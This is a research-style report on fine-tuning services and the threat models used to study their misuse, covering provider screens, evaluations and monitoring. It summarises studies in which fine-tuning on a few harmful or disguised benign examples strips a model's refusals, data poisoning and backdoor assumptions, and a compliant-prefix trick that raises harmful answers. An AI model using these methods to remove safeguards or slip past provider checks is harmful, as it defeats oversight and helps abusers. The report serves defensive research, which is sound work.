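# Who misuses model customization services, and what observed abuse says about threat models

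## Customization services and the people they might have to guard against

A customization service is a hosted product that lets customers adapt someone else's AI model. For example, a shop selling garden equipment may want a chatbot that can explain its returns policy and answer in the shop's style. The shop can rent a language model and adjust it instead of building one from scratch. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all sold such services. By April 2024, eight months after opening its own, OpenAI counted thousands of customer organizations and hundreds of thousands of trained models. Security researchers are interested in these services because a customer who can adjust a model may also be able to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

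There are two ways to adjust the model. The first is *customization by training*, which the industry calls fine-tuning. It changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. Suppose the garden shop has kept two thousand old support tickets. It pairs each customer's question with the reply a good employee sent, then uploads the pairs in a file. As Google Cloud describes the process, training changes the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the replies in the file. Afterwards the model answers roughly as the shop's staff would, even without instructions.

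*Customization by instruction* leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the instructions removes the customization. The shop writes a standing prompt ("You are Fern, a cheerful assistant who discusses only garden tools"), perhaps attaches a product catalogue for reference, and the model receives that text before every conversation.

Training and standing prompts can achieve some of the same things, such as giving a model a persona. A sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* trains a chatbot called Clippy to give correct answers sarcastically, and Google Cloud suggests training for personas that a prompt doesn't produce consistently enough. But a provider worried about misuse can inspect the training file, the run and the finished model before anyone uses the result. A standing prompt arrives with the requests, so the provider has to judge it while the model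 is already in use.

Most services customize a model without retraining all of it. Microsoft, for example, uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If a layer's weights are a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might learn two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), and the layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. This means learning about 131,000 new numbers instead of retraining 16.8 million. The file that holds the new numbers is called an *adapter*. Because it is small and separate from the model, people can also share it on its own, which matters a great deal for image models.

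### A hosted training job from upload to use

The customer begins with a text file containing one example per line. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones, drawn from historical, expert or logged data. Logged data warrants scrutiny because strangers typed much of it.

The next step is data screening. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a procedure in which software checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. The customer then pays nothing and gets a message naming the offending categories. This is fair to an honest customer with a messy dataset, but a dishonest customer can use the message as a hint about what to disguise.

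OpenAI has screened training files since it opened the service. ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance* mentions two filters at the launch, the company's public moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and the public moderation tool, at a very strict setting, had flagged none of the entries. This is only the customer's account, but if it is accurate, either the screen checked for something the public tool doesn't measure or it made a mistake.

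If the file passes, training starts. It takes minutes to hours; the example job in OpenAI's guide ran for about fifteen minutes. During training, the service saves checkpoints, which are complete working versions of the model. An earlier checkpoint is useful when the last version has memorized its training examples.

The provider then tests the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks it in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft does much the same by simulating conversations with the new model, and customers can't change its thresholds. This second check exists because a training file can produce a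 model that no longer refuses harmful requests even when each line of the file looks harmless.

Safety evaluations of fine-tuned models catch ordinary customers too. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training a model to plan data analyses when it began to fail the evaluations. The customer retrained with identical settings on an earlier dataset that had passed, and that failed too. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring, which suggests that the fault lay in the test.

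*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a more thorough inspection at this point. An auditing agent, which is a language model with tools, can read the training file and question the model before and after training. It then gives the whole job a risk score. Comparing the two versions of the model helps because harm may show up only as a change in behaviour.

The last stage is monitored use, which continues for as long as the model runs. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this process for GPT-5 and later models. Classifiers sort incoming requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI also encourages customers to attach an anonymous identifier for each of their own users, so that it can block one person without blocking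 the whole organization. Google introduced a similar identifier in November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Most of the models that OpenAI's customers have been able to train are older than GPT-5, so OpenAI's description of the classifier process doesn't include them. OpenAI states that its safety checks cover all fine-tuned models, but gives less detail.

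Of these protections, only the model's trained tendency to refuse is stored in its weights. (In this report, *safeguards* means those refusals together with the filters, monitoring and account checks around them.) Further training can erode these refusals, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that doing so cost under 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The data screen, the test of the finished model, the request classifiers and the power to close an account all remain with the provider, so no training file can change them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model's refusals but none of these other protections.

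### What is on offer in late 2026

Several companies let customers train closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Google is still expanding its service. In spring 2026, a customer who asked *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on Google's forum could not train any Gemini 3 model. On 20 November, Google made training of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as trainable in May 2026, with GPT-5 in private preview. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers training for Amazon's Nova models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, according to the July 2026 version of its *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

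The models in these lists that customers can train are mostly a generation or more behind the best ones they can rent. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, while AWS's *Models at a glance* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and related models as available for ordinary use. Google had already released Gemini 4 models when it opened training for 3.8 Flash. This gap limits what a malicious customer stands to gain, especially if they can download a free model of similar ability.

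The large clouds also train *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In February 2026 Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, to OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). Microsoft's list of models it will train includes Llama, Qwen and Ministral. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Llama 3.1 and also *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Hosted services are convenient, but a customer who dislikes the provider's checks can train the same weights elsewhere.

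Services for images and sound work on the same principles. Amazon's list of trainable models includes two image generators, Nova Canvas and Titan Image Generator. An image adapter can teach a generator a company's product, a drawing style or a particular person's face. *Voice cloning* uses recordings of a real person to make a model speak like them. Google's newest voice feature, in preview since 13 November 2026, is more limited. The customer picks an existing synthetic voice and describes in words how to change its age, pitch or accent.

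### OpenAI's exit

The best-known service of all is closing. OpenAI set out three dates for its self-serve platform, the one customers could use without a special arrangement:

- On 7 May 2026, organizations that had never trained a model lost the ability to start.
- On 2 July 2026, so did organizations that had not used a trained model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will lose it too.

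Models that customers have already trained keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. Many will stop working on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training job, when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions.

OpenAI gave its reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The email said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." Abuse was not among the stated reasons, and the notice on OpenAI's website doesn't mention it either. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, developers guessed that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. Abuse may still have played a part, since a company has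 little reason to bring up misuse in a note to paying customers, but the record doesn't support citing the closure as evidence that malicious customers had become a serious problem.

After the closure, customers could still train OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Microsoft was already recruiting the displaced customers in February 2026, when it advertised itself as the only provider that would still train GPT-4o from April. In April, Microsoft (2026) opened o4-mini training in more than a dozen regions at lower prices.

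### Six adversaries

A *threat model* describes who the adversary is, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what counts as their success. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* gives a typical one. The adversary is a customer of a training service who wants a malicious model and can only upload a dataset. They succeed if training produces a malicious model and the provider fails to notice.

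The definition of success is the easiest part of a threat model to get wrong. In a laboratory, an attack is successful if the model answers a list of forbidden questions. But a fraudster wants money, and has no use for a tampered model that writes no better phishing emails than a free one. The relevant measure is *marginal uplift*, which is what an abuser gains from a service beyond what the next best tool would give.

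The rest of this report uses six adversaries. "Adversary" is a slightly unfair word for one of them.

- An *open malicious customer* wants a model that answers what the original refuses, and needs an account, a little money and a file of plainly harmful examples that nobody stops.
- A *concealing malicious customer* wants the same thing, and needs the skill to disguise that intent well enough for the provider's checks to pass the job.
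- An *accidental customer* wants a better product and needs only an ordinary dataset; the damage is *accidental erosion*, a loss of safeguards after training on data that contains nothing harmful.
- A *data poisoner* is an outsider who wants an innocent customer's model to misbehave, and needs a way to plant examples in that customer's data, for instance by filing support tickets that the garden shop will later train on.
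- A *self-hoster* wants a model that no provider supervises, and needs an open-weight model and hardware they control, or just a copy of an *uncensored model*, one that somebody else has already altered so that it seldom refuses.
- An *access thief* wants to use or resell a service at another customer's expense and under that customer's name, and needs a stolen account or API key, the password with which a program calls the service.

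These people face different defences. Anyone who submits a training job is subject to the data screen and the test of the finished model, and a poisoner's examples go through the same checks inside someone else's file. The self-hoster faces neither. An access thief may not train anything, in which case only the monitoring of accounts and requests can stop them.

A provider may need to look beyond the training data to tell the three kinds of customer apart. Stanford HAI's brief sorts that data into openly harmful, disguised and harmless, categories that match the three kinds of customer. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that an attacker can deliberately choose harmless data because it weakens a model and passes moderation. A concealing customer and an accidental one could therefore upload the same file.

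The evidence about these six is uneven. Researchers can play the malicious customer themselves with a small budget and a test account, so papers are good at showing what abuse is possible. The main source on whether anyone outside a laboratory attempts it is the abuse reports that companies publish, which show what was caught and leave out whatever the company missed or never looked for. A defender with limited money has to use both kinds of evidence to choose whom to guard against, and must decide how much each should count.

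## Laboratory attacks and the adversaries they assume

In October 2023, about two months after OpenAI began letting customers train GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported an attack in which the researchers acted as an openly malicious customer. They trained the model on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Before and after training, they sent it 330 requests of kinds that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5 rose from 1.8% (about six) to 88.8% (about 293).

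The training examples and test requests didn't overlap, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, not just memorized ten bad answers. Using 100 examples raised the figure only to 91.8%. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, started at 0.3% and reached 50% with ten examples and 80% with fifty. The ten-example attack on Llama 2 took just five updates to the weights, while developers use thousands or millions of examples in safety training.

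The training objective helps explain why so few examples are enough. Write θ for the model's weights and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Training looks for the Δθ that minimizes

−Σ log *P*(reply | prompt; θ + Δθ),

where the sum runs over the examples in the file. In words, it makes each reply as probable as possible given its prompt. No term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse anything. Qi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes only shallow changes to a model, which a short run in another direction can undo.

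A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result with OpenAI's best model at the time. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training a model to refuse.) After training on 340 examples, the model gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 test prompts (94.9%), up from 4 (6.8%). The researchers put the total cost at under $245. That included about $63 for training, which they had to estimate because OpenAI didn't yet sell GPT-4 training openly.

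The altered GPT-4 also kept its abilities. It scored 81.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 82.0% before the attack. A GPT-3.5 altered in the same way scored 68.7%. So in 2023, someone who wanted a capable model without refusals had a reason to attack the best hosted one. That reason is weaker now because most models that customers can train are at least a generation behind the best.

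Both teams told OpenAI what they had found. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, their files had set off none of OpenAI's checks. Zhan and colleagues write that OpenAI added mitigations after hearing from them. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) describes a December 2023 test in which the filter on GPT-4 training blocked openly harmful datasets, but harmless ones passed and still weakened the model. The percentages from that autumn therefore apply to the services as they were then, and can't be used to predict what would happen if someone uploaded the same files today.

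### A dataset that is partly harmful

Much of the later research is about defence, and defence papers need a standard attack so that readers can compare their results. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, and Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, use nearly the same one. A customer uploads *n* examples. A share *p* is harmful, meaning that each example pairs a dangerous request with an answer that complies, and the rest is ordinary material for the customer's task. The provider controls the training and has some harmful examples of its own for reference, but it doesn't know which of the customer's examples are harmful. Liu and colleagues explicitly treat the harmful and ordinary examples as inseparable.

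The average error that training tries to reduce is then

*L* = *p* · *L*(harmful) + (1 − *p*) · *L*(ordinary).

The provider wants to reduce the error on the ordinary examples, since the customer is paying for that, while keeping the error on the harmful ones high. Plain training reduces both. To measure the damage, the researchers send the finished model a fixed list of malicious requests that weren't in its training data. The *harmful score* is the percentage of its answers that a classifier flags as harmful.

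In their default experiment, Nguyen and colleagues use Llama 2 with *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.2, so the file holds 800 school maths problems and 200 harmful examples. They test the model on 699 malicious requests.

- After training on 1,000 maths problems and nothing else, the harmful score is 2.05%, or about 14 answers.
- After training on the mixed file with no defence, it is 23.94%, or about 167 answers.
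- After training on the mixed file with Antibody, it is 1.24%, or about 9 answers.

One part of Antibody's method weights each training example by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the uploaded reply and to a stock refusal. If the refusal is more probable, the example is likely to be harmful and counts for less in the training. The method therefore uses the model's earlier safety training to separate harmful from harmless examples to some extent.

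More harmful data generally does more damage. In the undefended runs, 50 harmful examples in 1,000 gave a score of 10.68% and 250 gave 27.85%. But the starting score differs a lot between models. Liu and colleagues used Llama 3, and their undefended score was already 15.1% with no harmful examples in the file. It rose to 28.0% at *p* = 0.2, so more than half of the final score was not due to the harmful data.

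The two papers also report different results on whether file size matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger files did more damage when the harmful share stayed at 20%. Liu and colleagues held the share at 10% and increased the file from 500 examples to 2,500, and the undefended score moved between 24% and 28% without a clear trend. They used different models and training settings, so either result could be right for its own set-up. Neither paper establishes a number of harmful examples that a provider could treat as safe.

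It is hard to say who would upload such a file. Nguyen and colleagues write that the customer may have included the harmful data "intentionally or unintentionally", so the same value of *p* can describe several kinds of customer. That is reasonable when designing a training algorithm, which has to cope with the data whatever the motive, but it is less helpful in a threat model. A malicious customer who only wants a compliant model has no use for 800 maths problems, and an honest business would rarely have a file that is one-fifth harmful. The garden shop from the previous section would need 400 dangerous exchanges among its 2,000 support tickets, and someone there would presumably have noticed that many.

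The two teams support the setting mainly by citing earlier laboratory work, including Qi and colleagues' attacks. Liu and colleagues add that the provider could face legal liability for what the finished model produces, because it hosts the model. That is a sensible reason for a company to care, but it doesn't establish that anyone is mounting the attack.

Checking samples one at a time has a basic limit as a defence against malicious customers who conceal their intent, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute.

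### Poisoning someone else's data

A threat model for data poisoning has to assume that an outsider can get into somebody else's training file, whereas a malicious customer already controls their own. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the ability to insert malicious training examples is the most common assumption in the attack literature. Many of these attacks aim to create a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input.

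How plausible this is depends on where the data comes from. Li and colleagues point out that organizations often gather training examples from crowdworkers or open-source communities, and that these contributions are hard to check. But when they discuss privacy attacks, they say it is hard to assume that an attacker can write directly into a victim's data, because developers typically use private data that they have curated strictly.

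The garden shop falls somewhere in between. Strangers write its support tickets, but employees write the replies, and training teaches the model to produce the replies. A stranger who files a nasty ticket therefore supplies only the prompt. The risk is greater if a chatbot wrote the logged replies, or if the shop trains on text written entirely by outsiders.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack, including poisoning and backdoors. All six were relevant in practice, but poisoning studies tended to assume that the attacker controls an unrealistically large share of the data. The paper gives the example of a company where an outsider can reach 1% of the training data, and notes that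 most academic attacks need more.

The mixed-data experiments have the same problem if we read them as studies of poisoners. The smallest nonzero harmful share that either *Antibody* or *Surgery* tests is 5%. For the garden shop that means 100 tickets, but the outsider in Grosse and colleagues' example could reach only 20. The experiments don't show whether 20 would be enough.

Researchers also disagree about whether poisoning happens at all. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of real cases. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) looked for real cases in which the attacker had limited knowledge of the victim's model and found none. They rate such attacks "unrealistic" for the average company. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Raff and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned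 from its conversations and that Twitter users taught to post racist messages, but leave it out of their case studies because the users did this by hand.

Tay seems to me the wrong case to leave out, at least for the purposes of a customization service.

The attack on the 2016 chatbot took no technical skill, and it worked because a company let its model learn from whatever strangers typed. This one case is weak evidence for an adversary who appears so often in the literature.

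### What the threat models contain and omit

The table lists what each attack requires of the adversary. Where a paper gives no cost figure, the entry lists the main expense instead.

| Adversary | Goal | Skill | Money | Access | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open malicious customer | A model that stops refusing | Low | Under $0.20 for Qi and colleagues, under $245 for Zhan and colleagues | An account with a training service | Share of forbidden requests answered |
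| Concealing malicious customer | The same, without the provider noticing | Higher, including some knowledge of the checks | Training fee and preparation time | An account with a training service | Share of forbidden requests answered, after passing the checks |
| Accidental customer | A better product | Ordinary | Training fee | Their own account and data | None intended; researchers measure the rise in harmful answers |
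| Data poisoner | Misbehaviour in someone else's model | Varies with the route into the data | Mostly labour | Part of another customer's training data | Harmful answers, sometimes only after a cue |
| Self-hoster | A model that stops refusing | Able to run training software | Computing hardware | The model's weights | Share of forbidden requests answered |
| Access thief | Use or resale of another customer's service | Outside these threat models | Outside these threat models | A stolen account or key | Outside these threat models |

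The access thief's row is nearly empty because the papers assume an attacker who already has legitimate access. Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they have access to training data, weights, a training service, or a sharing site where they can publish a tampered adapter, but don't include access through a stolen account.

The experiments also leave out identity checks and account bans, so the attacker's account stays open from the first upload to the last question. A real provider may ask for a payment card or proof of identity, and may close the account once harmful requests start arriving. If that happens after an hour, the attacker needs a new identity as well as the 20 cents. Raff and colleagues recommend barriers of this kind, along with "know your customer" checks that compare how people use a service with what they would be expected to need.

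Laboratory studies also omit what the adversary could do instead. Raff and colleagues give an example from medicine. Researchers have shown that an attacker could alter a scan so that a diagnostic model mistakes cancer for healthy tissue, or the reverse, but an attacker with undetected access to the scan could more easily change the patient's record. Similarly, someone who might attack a customization service could more easily download an uncensored model, and a harmful score of 90% doesn't measure marginal uplift over that model.

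The score is also a poor measure of whether an answer would help anyone do harm. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether answers broke a usage policy, and the 2026 papers use an automatic classifier. Zhan and colleagues asked an expert whether each answer gave useful information, which comes closer to measuring potential harm. But the four prompts that the original GPT-4 answered concerned tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails for a multi-level marketing scheme and for payday loans. Each counts as much toward the final percentage as a request for help with a serious crime.

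These experiments show that an attack is feasible and roughly what it costs, but they can't show how often people attempt it, because the only attackers are the researchers. The researchers also assign the motive, and nobody acts on the model's answers, so there is no harm to measure.

### Are the adversaries realistic?

This complaint is older than customization services. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made it about research on fooling machine-learning systems such as spam filters. Many of the attacks in that research use *gradients*, which show how a small change to an input would alter a model's output. According to the paper, real attackers mostly use simple tactics, so companies have given this research low priority.

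Apruzzese and colleagues drew some of their evidence from a security company's detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The researchers reviewed these pages and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques known for decades. They also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. In their 2023 slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

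They also suggest why research tends to focus on single models, which are much easier to study than whole systems. It is hard to find a real system that researchers may openly attack, and hard to build a realistic imitation. For example, Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Research on customization faces the same difficulty. Researchers can mix 200 harmful examples into 800 maths problems in an afternoon, but they can't easily recreate a fraudster with a stolen payment card and a choice of three other tools. Once a few papers have used the mixture, later researchers have to use it too if they want comparable results.

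Laboratory studies also tend to leave out the cost of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none accounted for human effort. Researchers usually counted queries to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal who needed to act quickly might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

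*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the criticism that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It also argues that the burden of most defences against such attacks outweighs their benefit.

The argument by Apruzzese and colleagues applies only partly to customization services. Uploading ten examples is easy, unlike computing gradients against a hidden model, and Qi and Zhan and their colleagues did report costs in dollars. An open malicious customer is the sort of unsophisticated attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues expect. The argument applies more strongly to the concealing customer, who must do skilled work to get something that may be available elsewhere with no work.

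Defenders of worst-case research reply that a defence has to survive attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and broke seven of them with new techniques. Anyone who had judged those defences only by existing attacks would have trusted them. The 2023 attacks on OpenAI's service also support the reply, since Zhan and colleagues' disclosure led the company to add protections without waiting for evidence of criminal misuse.

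This is a good argument for running the tests. It doesn't settle how much a provider should spend on what they uncover, and for that Raff and colleagues offer a simple calculation. They have classifiers such as fraud detectors in mind, but the same reasoning applies to any defence that makes a product slightly worse for honest users. Suppose a model is right a fraction *A* of the time, a fraction *q* of its uses are attacks, and a defence lowers its accuracy by *z*. Assume that every attack succeeds against the undefended model, and that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. Leaving aside the cost of building the defence, it breaks even when

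*z* = *A* · *q*.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of uses, the defence is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If attacks occur in one of every 10,000 uses, the limit falls to about 0.01 points, and hardly any defence would meet it.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can do far more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack does a thousand times the damage of an ordinary error, the same equation allows a loss of about 8.6 points even at one attack in 10,000. A provider can therefore justify a loss that large to defend against a rare adversary, but only if it can estimate how rare the attacks are and how much damage each one does, and laboratory attacks supply neither figure.

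## Harmless customer data that weakens safeguards

Customers with no bad intent can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. If a garden shop trains a model on its support tickets, the model gets better at answering questions about hoses, but it may also become slightly more willing to explain how to defraud a pensioner. The shop's staff didn't intend this and probably won't notice it. Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly shown that harmless data can have this effect, but the size of the effect varies widely between them.

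### The first tests, in 2023

Qi and colleagues, who ran the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on harmless data. They made one pass through each of Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They measured the share of 330 prohibited requests that drew answers with the highest harmfulness rating. For GPT-3.5, training on Alpaca raised that share nearly sixfold, from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. By comparison, training GPT-3.5 on ten openly harmful examples produced a share of 88.8%.

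In both models and with every harmless dataset, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly.

GPT-4's results depended heavily on which harmless data it received. For *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, sent it 520 harmful requests before and after training. The share of answers with the worst grade was:

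- 0.8% before any training;
- 1.3% after 1,000 Alpaca examples;
- 34.4% after 10,000 passages from books, each cut in two so that the model learned to supply the second half;
- 71.2% after 100 examples from a safety dataset, with harmless answers to questions such as whether Mexicans are uncivilized;
- 80.8% after the book passages followed by the Alpaca examples.

The researchers got these figures by adding the opening words of a compliant answer, followed by "Step 1", to each request. The unmodified GPT-4 almost always refused even then. A user who knew this trick could get the 80.8% rate from the last model, but without the added words the rate was only 3.5%, which is closer to what a casual user would see.

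*We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same result with a story. Bob trains GPT-4 on innocent data for his business, and Alice, a drug smuggler, discovers that his model will help plan her next trip. The sample answer came from a real trained model and suggests hiding goods in vehicles or luggage and using false documents. The model should have refused, although a working smuggler would already know everything in the answer.

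### Newer models and specialist fields

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* repeated the Alpaca and Dolly experiments with two newer open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. The researchers trained each model on each dataset five times and tested the resulting models with 440 unsafe requests. Harmful answers increased in every case.

They also trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became *less* harmful. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra protection during training or use. Partway through the tests, OpenAI emailed them a warning that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test questions were about that. OpenAI's monitoring evidently worked, at least on researchers who did not try to hide what they were doing.

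The table shows harmful-answer rates from two studies of open-weight models. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 10,000 Alpaca examples. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) trained much smaller models on public medical, legal and financial datasets and sent them 200 harmful requests.

| Study | Model | Training data | Before | After |
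|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma 2 2B | Medicine | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma 2 2B | Law | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma 2 2B | Finance | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Medicine | 8.5% | 13.3% |
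| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Law | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 8.5% | 11.2% |

Every rate rose, though some only slightly. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, successive versions of the same company's model, had the same training, yet one lost far more of its safeguards than the other. Paramkusham's results are more reassuring for a business with a narrow purpose, but they are less certain because the test counted any answer without a recognizable refusal as harmful.

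Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested five specialist models that other people had already published, so their work is closer to real practice. The three models built on Llama 2 refused all 100 general harmful requests. Of the two built on Google's Gemma 2, a medical model failed to refuse one request and a finance model failed to refuse 21.

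Models answered harmful requests more often when the requests fell within their own specialty. The finance version of Gemma 2 answered 71.8% of 142 harmful financial requests, and the medical version of Llama 2 answered 28.8% of harmful medical ones. A company that used only the general test would have given that medical model a perfect score. Chhabra and colleagues compare these models with repaired versions, not with the originals, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness the specialist training caused.

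Medicine is the most studied field, and the results are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in multi-turn Japanese medical conversations and scores their safety, with higher scores meaning safer. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and a medical model trained from it scored 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-weight version, so a bigger model didn't help. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical family of medical models was consistently safer than the models it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Specialist training can evidently preserve safeguards if the developer takes care.

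The effect extends beyond text. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to discuss images, and its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 18.8%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakening of safeguards in models that take sound as input.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

One explanation is that nearly every example in a customer's file is a request followed by a helpful answer, so training on it may make the model more inclined to go along with any request, including a harmful one.

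Zhang and colleagues looked for this drift inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. They took 100 harmful requests and paired each with one reply that complied and one that refused. For a given layer, they then calculated

*v* = average activations for complying replies − average activations for refusals.

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space that runs from refusing to complying. A second direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers, the two directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that recognizing a harmful request and deciding whether to comply are largely separate processes.

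After harmless training, the model's activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its response to harmful requests had shifted far toward compliance. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title.

This suggested a way to find risky examples before training. DataShield gives each example the score

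*s* = (activations for the uploaded reply − activations for the model's own reply) · *v*.

The dot measures how far the difference between the two replies points towards compliance. A high score means that the uploaded reply is more compliant than what the model would have written itself. (To save time, the method estimates the model's own reply from its activations at the end of the request.)

The scores predicted damage well. Llama 3 answered 12.8% of harmful requests before this training, 36.8% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and 63.8% after training on the 1,000 with the highest scores. Training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores reduced the rate to 1.5%.

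In the larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the 2,000 highest-scoring of the 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained on the rest. This cut the rate from 61.8% to 32.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 61.8% to 26.8% for Qwen2.5. Both rates were still far above their levels before training. A few bad examples can't explain the erosion, since so much of it remained without those 2,000.

The riskiest examples in Dolly tended to be open-ended questions and brainstorming tasks with long answers. One high-scoring example explains how to get out of school by holding a thermometer to a light bulb. The safest tasks were sorting text into categories and finding facts in a given passage. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the garden shop would take less risk with a model that forwards tickets to the right department than with one that chats about gardening.

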